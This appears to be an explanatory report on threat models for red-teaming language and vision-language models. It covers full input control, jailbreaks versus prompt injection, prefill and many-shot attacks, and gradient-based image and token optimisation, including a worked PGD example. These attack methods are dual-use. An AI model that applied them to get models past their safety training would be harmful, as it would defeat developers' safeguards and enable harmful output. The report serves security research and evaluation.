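# Worst-Case Threat Models in AI Red-Teaming: Full Control of Inputs as an Upper Bound on Vulnerability

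## What does it mean for an attacker to control a model's inputs?

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its attacker. The term goes back to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2025) traces the term from there through cybersecurity and airport security to AI. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines AI red-teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, for flaws, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. For example, a tester might try to get a chatbot to explain something its developer trained it to refuse.

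Many red-teaming studies test models that accept images as well as text, and many let the tester choose every image and every word that reaches the model. Researchers then present the share of successful attacks as an upper bound on the model's vulnerability, since a real attacker would usually control less. A deployed assistant takes in text and images from several people at once, and few attackers can supply all of it. Studies differ considerably, though, in what they count as "every word".

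### Threat models

A threat model specifies an attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and budget. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, the attacker's goal is to make a text-only model fulfil a given harmful request. The attacker knows common techniques but nothing about the model's architecture, parameters or training. The attacker can send prompts, read the replies, and use a second language model to rewrite prompts that failed. The budget is a fixed number of queries, *B*.

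Two standard terms describe what an attacker knows about a model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides the black-box case by whether the attacker gets the model's probabilities for each possible next word or just the finished text.

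A threat model must also specify what the attacker may change. In *VisInject* (2026), the attacker uses white-box access to a set of models to prepare an image. When attacking the target assistant, the attacker can change only the pixels of that image and cannot query the assistant beforehand. Researchers call this a transfer attack because the attacker prepares it on one model and uses it on another.

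An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack against it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a layer that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the layer, those who know that some such layer exists, and those who know its exact rule. The experiments replay fixed attacks, so they test only unaware attackers, and the paper claims no robustness against those who know the rule. All three kinds of attacker control the whole prompt, but their strength also depends on what they know about the defence.

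The resources allowed to the attacker differ just as widely. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power because they want to know whether an attacker can break a defence at all. They do not consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in 24 hours. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) allows far less. The attacker submits one prompt, gets one reply, and has no chance to adapt.

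The result of a test is usually an attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge marks as successful, though studies differ in how they count repeated tries. The paper treats the ASR as an estimate of a quantity defined by the threat model, which specifies the criterion of success, the distribution of harmful requests and the conditions under which the attacker works. An ASR of 60% therefore has no definite meaning without its threat model.

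### From pixels to tokens

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text or actions. Its core is usually a language model, which cuts text into short pieces, or tokens, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often add images by building on existing networks. An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, and a small mapping network converts these into the form that the language model expects for text. In MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, the mapping is a single linear layer; Qwen-VL compresses every picture into a sequence of 256 embeddings. The language model processes the picture and text embeddings together and in the same way. If a user submits a scanned invoice and asks "what do we owe?", the model receives both as one sequence of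 embeddings. Words printed on the invoice can influence the answer, and so can changes to its pixels that a person would hardly notice.

### Who writes what

Take an assistant that a company gives to its accounts department. It reads scanned invoices, answers questions about them and looks up suppliers on the web. Three people might attack it:

- a user at the company, who chooses both the scan and the question;
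- a supplier, who controls only the image of the invoice, while an honest clerk types the question;
- a stranger, who has bought one advertisement on a page that the assistant visits and controls nothing else.

The system prompt usually comes first in the model's input. The application's developer writes it, and it contains standing instructions such as "answer only questions about invoices". Verma and colleagues point out that a consumer application inserts the user's words into a larger prompt that the user cannot edit directly.

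Users write their own text, but someone else may have made the images they upload. In the first version of its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) sorts messages by role: platform, developer, user, assistant and tool. The user role covers both input from end users and other data supplied by the application, so a supplier's invoice can carry the same label as the clerk's own message. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the document, quotes a default that the model must treat instructions inside images, attachments and tool outputs as information, not as orders. This is a norm for the model's behaviour, and the software does not enforce it. NIST traces many weaknesses of these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through one channel, and compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form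 runs as a database command.

An attacker may also control earlier turns of the conversation. In an ordinary chat product, the user and the model write these turns and the application stores them. But developers who call a model through its API, or programming interface, can often submit a history that never took place. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted models, describes an attack of this kind called many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the model's context with hundreds of fabricated dialogues.

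The opening of the answer looks like output, but it can be input too. A language model writes one token at a time and computes each from everything before it, including its own answer so far. If someone fixes the first *k* tokens of the answer, the model continues from there:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ the pre-written opening of the response, and $P_M$ the model's probabilities for the next token. Supplying this opening is called prefilling. In *J-Anchor* (2026), the opening ranges from a short phrase of agreement to several sentences or part of a response. Safety training often makes a refusal likely right after a harmful request, but an answer that already begins with agreement is past that point. Users of a typical chat window cannot prefill responses, though some hosted services let developers do so through an API. Struppek,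 Gleave and Pelrine (2026) stress in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that whoever runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, controls the opening.

A model receives web pages, search results and tool outputs while it works. Whoever runs the page or tool can write this material, as can anyone they allow to contribute, such as sellers, commenters and advertisers. NIST calls the ability to alter this material "resource control" and distinguishes it from "query access", the ability to send requests to the model directly. Training data and weights are not inputs in either sense. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples, changes the model itself rather than its inputs.

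### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party plants in material the model reads while serving an honest user. It is visual when the instructions are in an image or on a screen. Usage varies, and Verma and colleagues note that many authors also speak of "direct" prompt injection when users themselves override the application's instructions. NIST uses both "direct" and "indirect" prompt injection.

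Whether an output results from an attack can depend on who wrote the instruction. Suppose the assistant falsely states that a supplier's bank account has changed. If a clerk asked for that sentence as material for a fraud-awareness course, the assistant did its job. A later Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has models obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer form of answer. If the supplier planted the request in the scan, the same sentence is a successful injection. When a user controls all the inputs, getting the assistant to write this sentence doesn't reveal a vulnerability, because the user is allowed to ask for it.

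In a survey of jailbreaks against AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the channel through which an attack enters from its goal. Their survey is an SoK, or "systematization of knowledge". They count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, so an invoice that only makes the assistant summarise the wrong document would not count.

An input's appearance matters more to some attackers than to others. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues note in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that a malicious user doesn't need stealth, while a third-party attacker may face stricter constraints. The supplier's scanned invoice, for example, has to get past a clerk, who may well question it if it is covered in coloured static.

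### How far "full control" reaches

Full input control is the assumption that the attacker chooses all the text and images the model receives from outside, with no need to look innocent. The difficulty lies in "from outside". Carlini and colleagues write the model's input as

$$P_{pre} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{post}$$

where $X$ is the attacker's part, $P_{pre}$ and $P_{post}$ are the parts before and after it that the attacker cannot touch, and the bars mean joining end to end. In their tests on chatbots, $X$ is the attacker's own message. The earlier conversation sits in $P_{pre}$, and $P_{post}$ contains the marker after which the model begins its reply. They contrast this with earlier work by Jones and colleagues, whose attacker writes the entire prompt or at least the text immediately before the reply. Holding that last position makes an attack much easier, they argue. Chatbots do not grant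 it, though a code-completion tool may.

In the invoice example, $X$ depends on who the attacker is. For the user at the company, $X$ is both the scan and the question. For the supplier, $X$ is only the scan, and the clerk's question is part of the fixed input. For the stranger, $X$ is a rectangle on a web page.

Published threat models differ on what an attacker can control. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak robustness, include white-box attackers with full access to parameters and gradients, but exclude pre-written answer openings, fine-tuning and access to training data. They want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour rather than from outside manipulation. This combination makes more sense as a decision about what to measure than as a description of a real attacker, since anyone who holds the weights can also write the start of the answer.

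Verma and colleagues group attacks by five points of entry, ordered from least to most access: the application's input box, the API with its generation settings, the retrieved documents and tools, the model's internals, and the training process. They leave attacks on VLMs out of scope. The black-box attacker of Mia and colleagues controls both user input and external content, but has no access to the system prompt, parameters or infrastructure. Chouldechova and colleagues, by contrast, count changing the system prompt as a possible way to jailbreak a model. Maple and colleagues let their attacker choose any single text prompt, but not images, earlier turns or the system prompt. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to full input control of a VLM, with a black-box user who supplies both text and image over a series of turns.

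Constrained attackers control only some inputs or must keep their changes within stated limits, and often both restrictions apply. In *VisInject*, the attacker controls only the image and has a perturbation budget, which limits the change to each pixel to 16 steps on a scale of 255. The supplier in the invoice example could have more freedom, because a supplier designs the invoice and can print any sentence on it. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) studies an attacker whose position is close to the stranger's. This attacker is an ordinary member of a shopping, classifieds or social media site who can add one piece of text to their own listing or, in a separate setting, slightly alter one image. In the image setting, about 95% of the pixels in the agent's screenshot stay unchanged.

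The table arranges these positions from most control to least.

| Level of control | What the attacker chooses | What others choose | In the invoice example | Published case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole context | System prompt, all messages, start of the answer | Nothing the model reads | Someone running a private copy of the model | Struppek and colleagues, for the start of the answer |
| Full input control | All user text and images, over one or more turns | System prompt, start of the answer | The user | *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* |
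| One text message | A single prompt | Everything else | A user who types a question but attaches no scan | Maple and colleagues |
| One image | Its pixels, sometimes within a budget | The question and the system prompt | The supplier | *VisInject* |
| Part of a page | One image or one piece of text | The rest of the page, the task and the system prompt | The stranger | *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* |

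## Why do evaluators assume an attacker who controls everything?

Of the three people who might attack the invoice assistant, only the user comes close to controlling the whole input. Evaluators give their test attackers full control anyway, for four reasons. Security engineers have long assumed a well-informed enemy. A person jailbreaking a chatbot does write the whole message. Some researchers want to know a model's worst behaviour whether or not anyone would provoke it. And a single test against a very strong attacker is expected to cover weaker ones too. The field started with the opposite assumption, as the researchers who first fooled neural networks with images mostly studied an attacker who could change almost nothing.

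### From invisible changes to free choice

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category such as "cat" or "stop sign". Around 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small to see could make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had previously got right. Most later papers on defences kept the small change as a rule of the game. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same set-up in well over fifty of them. The attacker receives a picture $x$, drawn at random from the data, whose correct label is $y$. The attacker then looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ within a budget $\epsilon$:

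$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, the budget applies to each pixel separately.

Many of these papers described their subject as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found none. The most common example in the literature was a stop sign altered very slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. But someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down without using machine learning. The pixel budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Viewers would barely notice a picture shifting sideways by one pixel, yet for most pictures this counts as a large change under the budget.

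Gilmer and colleagues proposed sorting attackers by how freely they can choose the input:

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that leave its content intact | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright detector, and the viewers put up with it |
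| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | People banned from an area disguise themselves from face-recognition cameras while guards watch for odd behaviour |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | A spammer writes any email that delivers the advertisement and gets past the filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

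Full input control is the last row of the table, applied to a vision-language model. The supplier in the invoice example belongs in a higher row, because the scan has to look like an invoice to the clerk.

More freedom makes the attacker's job much easier. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defence then known for a classifier of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that kept within a set limit on pixel changes. They ignored the limit and changed background pixels at will, leaving the digit easy to read, and the defended classifier failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries and without access to the model's weights. As examples of unconstrained input, they collected pictures from Twitter, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone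 app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote this critique and had earlier helped to establish the pixel-limit game, defended the game as a tool for basic research. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he compared it to drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. On his account, the limit served mainly to let testers score a classifier on new pictures without paying people to label every attack image, which is slow and expensive. It had little to do with making the changes invisible. If the attacker can change a picture of a cat only a little, the tester can safely assume that it still shows a cat. Goodfellow wanted the limit to be as large as this assumption allowed. He had hoped that a simple solution to the game would also work on inputs outside it. Instead, the best defences came from optimising directly for the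 game's score, and they did not generalise beyond the limit.

Jailbreak tests don't have this labelling problem. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), an automated judge computes a score $\mathcal{J}(q, r)$ from the harmful request $q$ and the model's response $r$. The attack image is not an input to the score, so the tester can let the attacker use any image and still score the response. When Carlini and colleagues attacked vision-language models in 2023, they set no effective limit on pixel changes and saw no inherent reason to keep them small.

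Pixel limits have since returned in studies where an honest user handles the attacker's image. In *VisInject*, a user uploads the image and asks the assistant to describe it or extract its text. This gives the attacker a reason to be subtle, which Gilmer and colleagues had looked for and not found. Their objection still partly applies, because the user has probably never seen the original image and can't compare the two. The attacker only needs an image that looks ordinary. This makes it a case of non-suspicious input, and a pixel budget only roughly captures that requirement.

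### An enemy who knows the system

The security tradition behind worst-case testing goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and machines, must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. The key, which correspondents agree on and can change, stays secret. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if too many people hold a secret system, any engagement involving one of them may expose it. He wanted the French army to replace its code dictionary with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

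In the modern version of the principle, given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Shannon built the same assumption into a mathematical theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where the enemy knows the whole set of possible encryptions and the probability of each key. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since users must expect the enemy to eventually find out how their system works.

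Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they argue for testing AI defences against attackers who know how the defences work. Two of the defences they tested try to keep a model on its user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Against these two, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but when the researchers adapted their search for attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 95% of the time.

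Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to assume white-box access and an adaptive attacker, but it gives no reason to let the attacker write all the inputs, because it concerns only what attackers know. Shannon's enemy intercepts messages but doesn't compose them. Cryptographers specify an attacker's access separately from what the attacker knows, for example by stating whether the attacker can have chosen texts encrypted. In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on prompt injection, the "worst-case" attacker has the model's weights and knows everything in its context, but writes only the part that comes from a third party. Similarly, a supplier who knew every detail of the invoice assistant still couldn't type the clerk's question.

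Researchers don't all agree even on how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Gilmer and colleagues quote an earlier warning by Huang and colleagues that an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and the data can reconstruct a classifier exactly and plan the best possible attack on it. An analysis that assumes this much knowledge is too pessimistic if no real attacker could have it. Gilmer and colleagues add that a social media site might ban someone after a single forbidden upload, leaving little opportunity to probe its filter.

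### The user who writes the whole message

Full input control is realistic for jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user. Carlini and colleagues distinguish this malicious user, who can write whatever might produce the forbidden answer, from a malicious third party, who plants a prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues observe that jailbreaks usually concern content that is harmful to the public, whereas injections tend to harm particular users by exposing private data, deleting files or sending messages in their name.

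*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* models the attacker as a malicious user who can construct any image and accompanying text and submit them as one message, but has no access to weights, gradients or token probabilities. Anyone with an account on a chatbot that accepts images could send such a message.

A malicious user's control has limits too. The attacker in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in literary form, cannot alter the system's instructions, see the model's internal states or change its decoding settings, which govern how it picks each token. An ordinary customer faces roughly the same restrictions. The study also allows only one message, although real customers can usually send another. The study uses these limits to isolate the effect of literary structure on 26 models.

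The realism argument doesn't extend to attackers who are third parties. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of visual prompt injection, an agent receives an instruction from its user and an image from elsewhere. The attacker controls only the image, so the planted instruction has to compete with a clear and legitimate task. A tester who also writes the user's text can remove the competing task. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the attacker puts subtly altered but harmless pictures online. When people include these pictures in their requests, a guard model, which screens inputs for safety, flags them as unsafe and the service turns the users away. The attacker doesn't know what those people will ask, so the pictures must work with many different questions. The paper contrasts this with traditional jailbreaking, in which the attacker crafts both the image and the prompt.

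### Worst cases with no attacker in mind

Some evaluators test a model with hostile inputs to learn how badly it can behave, rather than to imitate any attacker. Carlini and colleagues distinguish this purpose from preparing for real adversaries, such as people who try to get malware past a detector. For example, engineers may want to know how a self-driving car copes with the most hostile situation possible, even if they don't believe anyone would try to make it crash. Carlini and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how badly models can behave. For the most part they had no practical adversary in mind and wanted any valid input that achieved the attack's goal, though they thought their attacks would probably work for malicious users and third parties too.

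Some alignment researchers believe that sufficiently advanced models could threaten humanity's existence. If they are right, Carlini and colleagues argue, an attack that made such a model misaligned even once would be devastating, however well the model behaved on average. Their own experiments tested for a much milder failure, output containing words from a list of toxic terms, because a program can check for that easily. They expected the same attacks to trigger other bad behaviour in larger and more capable systems, which is plausible but goes beyond what they tested.

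A rare failure also matters more when someone is looking for it. Goodfellow points out that an attacker can search for a single input that causes a mistake and then send it repeatedly. Kerckhoffs similarly observed that an enemy who has broken one enciphered message can immediately read every other message written with the same key. Without an attacker, a failure that requires a very peculiar image may never occur in use, and how often it occurs matters more than whether it is possible.

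In Goodfellow's example, a defence called adversarial logit pairing made an image classifier more accurate under attack but less accurate on normal pictures. If every error is equally bad, the defence is worth using only when at least about 7.1% of inputs come from attackers. People who worry about catastrophic failures would reject that assumption. If one failure could be thousands of times worse than an ordinary mistake, worst-case behaviour can matter more than average performance even when attacks are very rare. When the risk is a chatbot swearing at someone, average performance is a better guide.

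### One test for many attackers

Finally, assuming full control reduces the amount of testing needed. Testing the user, the supplier and the stranger separately would take three sets of experiments, and a deployed assistant faces many more kinds of attacker. Gilmer and colleagues note that a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one. A model that withstands a user who chooses both the scan and the question should therefore also withstand a supplier who chooses only the scan, if both attackers have the same goal.

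A model that resists weak attackers may still fail against strong ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on a model's vulnerability $V$ from its robustness $R$ to small changes in the input: $V \leq 1 - R$. The bound does not cover jailbreaks and prompt injections, which depart too far from the original input. For these, the paper proposes only an estimate fitted to data. This is a reason to start with a strong attacker, because good results from a narrow test may not be evidence of robustness to other attacks.

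Testing against a strong attacker covers weaker ones only if the tester finds the strong attacker's best moves. Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker. A paper might report, for example, that its defence holds up better when attackers can see the weights than when they can't. The better-informed attackers could have ignored the weights and copied the others, so the result shows that their search missed stronger attacks. Such mistakes were common in research on image classifiers, where later work showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported.

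How much work the test saves also depends on its result. If a thorough search under full control succeeds on only 1% of attack goals, the developer has learned something about every weaker attacker with those goals. If it succeeds on 90%, the supplier might do equally well or fail every time, so the developer still has to run the supplier's test. Studying one real attacker closely can then be more useful. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues designed against a single trick, deliberately misspelling words typical of spam. The filter would still have failed in the worst case, but spammers commonly used that trick at the time.

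### Does the defender need a chance of winning?

Gilmer and colleagues also argue that a useful threat model must be non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack or defence always succeeds. The attacker must face real restrictions but still be able to do damage within them. Full input control may not meet this condition. When Carlini and colleagues let an attacker optimise the image freely, the attack succeeded every time on all the open VLMs they tested, so that threat model was trivial by this standard.

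Shannon proved that a cipher can keep a message perfectly secret even from an enemy who knows the system and has unlimited time, provided there are at least as many possible keys as messages. But the cipher's user holds a key that the enemy lacks. Someone defending an open-weight model has no such secret from an attacker who can study the model at leisure and fully control its inputs. The defender's remaining options are mostly outside the model. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, mention a voice assistant that notifies its owner whenever it receives a command, which could expose an attack even if the speech recogniser had been fooled.

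Evaluators of alignment can reply that they want to know whether a model keeps to its developer's rules on every input it might receive, not to design a game. Finding that a model doesn't is informative, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that does. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism is compatible with this reply, because it is aimed at papers that claim to improve security. They suggest that work on small perturbations might do better to present itself as a contribution to machine learning. Goodfellow likewise valued the pixel-limit game for its clarity and difficulty while denying that it modelled real threats.

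The reply works only if the evaluator makes no claim about real attackers. A researcher who presents the same result as an upper bound on the danger to a company's invoice assistant is making a security claim again, and has to say who the attacker is and what they can change.

A test that every model fails can't show which model is safer, or whether this year's version improves on the last. One way to compare models is by the effort needed to break them. Kerckhoffs asked for a cipher that was indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically, and Shannon devoted part of his theory to the labour needed to break a cipher. Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave effort aside, but if one model breaks after ten attempts and another only after ten million, the difference matters to anyone choosing between them.

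## How do testers search for the worst possible image or text?

Full input control gives a tester far too many inputs to try one by one. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels can take about $10^{362{,}507}$ forms. Testers therefore need a score that measures how close each input is to success, and a method that uses the score to find better inputs. With access to a model's weights, they can get both by treating the attack as an optimisation problem. The process is similar to training a network, except that testers adjust the input instead of the weights to make a desired output likely.

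### The target and the loss

Carlini and colleagues chose a short harmful opening in advance and searched for inputs that made the model likely to begin its answer with it. Once a model had begun this way, it went on producing harmful text without further help. They point out that optimising for the harmfulness of the full answer would take a lot of computation, because the tester would have to run the model once for every token and then trace the input's influence back through all of those runs. Attackers who control only the inputs have to get the model to write the opening because, unlike attackers who can prefill the answer, they can't write it themselves.

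If the opening consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, the search looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \mathcal{L}(x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's part of the input, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. The term $p_\theta(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to a target token, given the input and the earlier target tokens. The sum, called the cross-entropy, is small when the target is likely. Suppose the target has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, which add up to about 3.22, and the model would produce the whole target 4% of the time. Most of the loss comes from the second token, so raising that token's probability can reduce the loss most. The tester supplies the earlier target tokens instead of waiting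 for the model to produce them, so a single run of the model yields all three probabilities.

Testers have to choose the target carefully. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. A bare "sure" would be a worse target for a text attack, because the search might find words that tell the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Qi and colleagues did not use requests in their search. They optimised an image to make 66 derogatory sentences likely, then gave it to MiniGPT-4 together with several kinds of harmful request. The model complied with requests about violence and crime 84% of the time, compared with 50% with an ordinary picture.

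A low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. In one text attack by Carlini and colleagues, the open chat model Vicuna swore as intended, then added that it was kidding. Their program checked only for the target word, so it counted the attack as a success.

### Moving pixels

Pixel values can change by small amounts, so a tester with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel. For each one, the gradient shows whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss. The standard way to use this information is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied as an attack on image classifiers. Their attacker raises the loss on the correct label. A jailbreak lowers the loss on a chosen target, so the sign of the step changes:

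$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\left(x^{(k)} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(k)})\right)\right)$$

The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount, $\alpha$, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ then moves any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

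A picture with two pixels is enough to show the procedure. Let the pixels have the values 100 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and let the target be a single token with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -2 - 0.1(x_1 - 100) + 0.05(x_2 - 200)$$

At the start, the gradient is about $+0.09$ for the first pixel and $-0.04$ for the second. The attack should therefore darken the first and brighten the second. With a step of 10 and a perturbation budget of 16 per pixel, it proceeds like this:

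| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Probability of target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 200 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| After step 1 | 90 | 210 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Step 2, before projection | 80 | 220 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Step 2, after projection | 84 | 216 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The second step takes both pixels past the budget, and the projection moves them back to the edge of the budget. An attacker with full input control has no budget and can continue until the pixels reach 0 and 255, where the probability exceeds 0.999. In a real VLM, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the attacker recomputes it at every step. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 adjustable values instead of two, but one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all of them.

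PGD only moves downhill from where it starts, so it could settle on a mediocre image when a far better one exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but they did not rule out isolated inputs with far more extreme losses. Their evidence also comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, which are much simpler than a VLM.

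In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to attack vision-language models. They started each attack from an image of random noise, set no effective limit on how much it could change, and ran at most 500 steps with a step size of 0.2. The attacks aimed to make the models produce toxic phrases, and the accompanying text came from ordinary conversations. Every attack succeeded on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. Measured by total distance, the average change from the starting noise was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the others. The researchers attributed such differences to details of how developers build the models.

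Some image attacks do not need the language model's weights. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, used only the image encoder, which is often a publicly available network such as CLIP. They started with a picture of something forbidden, computed its embedding $H_{harm}$, and adjusted a harmless-looking picture until the encoder gave it nearly the same embedding:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \left\| H_{harm} - \mathcal{I}(x) \right\|_2$$

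Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the encoder. The search usually took 10 to 15 minutes on a free-tier graphics processor. The attacker then adds a vague question about how to make the things shown in the image. The text contains nothing to refuse, and the language model receives the forbidden subject only through the image.

### Why text is harder

A token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token. Suppose a model's embeddings had only two numbers each, with "invoice" at (1.0, 0.0) and "receipt" at (0.6, 0.7). A gradient step from "invoice" might lead to (0.9, 0.1), which is not the embedding of any token. The nearest token is still "invoice", so rounding to it undoes the step. Switching to "receipt" does change the input, but the gradient only estimates the effect of small changes around "invoice" and may be wrong for one this large.

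One workaround is to search among blends of tokens. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes a method that keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position. The model receives a weighted mixture of embeddings, which the attacker can adjust using gradients, and the mixture sharpens until one token has nearly all the weight. The method's weakness is that a mixture that works may stop working once it is converted back into text.

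Qi and colleagues compared image and text attacks directly. An image takes up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, so they optimised 32 tokens of text to minimise the same loss on the same sentences for the same number of steps. The text attack needed about 12 times as much computation and never reached as low a loss. With the optimised text, MiniGPT-4 complied with requests for attacks on social groups 59% of the time, compared with 79% with the optimised image and 26% with an ordinary picture. On requests about violence and crime, it complied less often with the optimised text (24%) than with no attack (50%).

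There are also far fewer possible texts than images. By their estimate, 32 tokens allow only about $10^{128}$ combinations. Yet they did not conclude that text was inherently safer, and warned that better search methods might narrow the gap.

### Do the models resist, or do the attacks fail?

Carlini and colleagues had found a similar gap. They tested two text attacks on three open models: GPT-2, which had no chat or safety training, LLaMA, which had no explicit safety training, and Vicuna, which had been tuned to avoid harmful output. The attacks could change up to 30 tokens and tried to make the model produce one to three tokens of toxic text after an ordinary conversation. The stronger attack, ARCA, succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna when its tokens came after the user's question. When they came before the question, the rates were 67%, 2% and 6%. The other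 attack, GBDA, which searches among blends of tokens, never exceeded 1% on Vicuna.

Either Vicuna's training had made it robust, or the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would have worked. To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues borrowed an idea from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). That paper's test modifies an image classifier so that every picture is certain to have an altered version that fools it, then checks whether the attack finds one. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attacks used in the original evaluation failed this test.

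Carlini and colleagues built their test cases by brute force on GPT-2. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia and placed many token sequences in front of each, sampling a million where there were too many to try them all. They then collected continuations that occurred about once in a million tries. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it may close a bracket instead if the preceding text opened one just before the name. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the rare continuation, and the researchers already knew that at least one did.

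| Tokens the attack may use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

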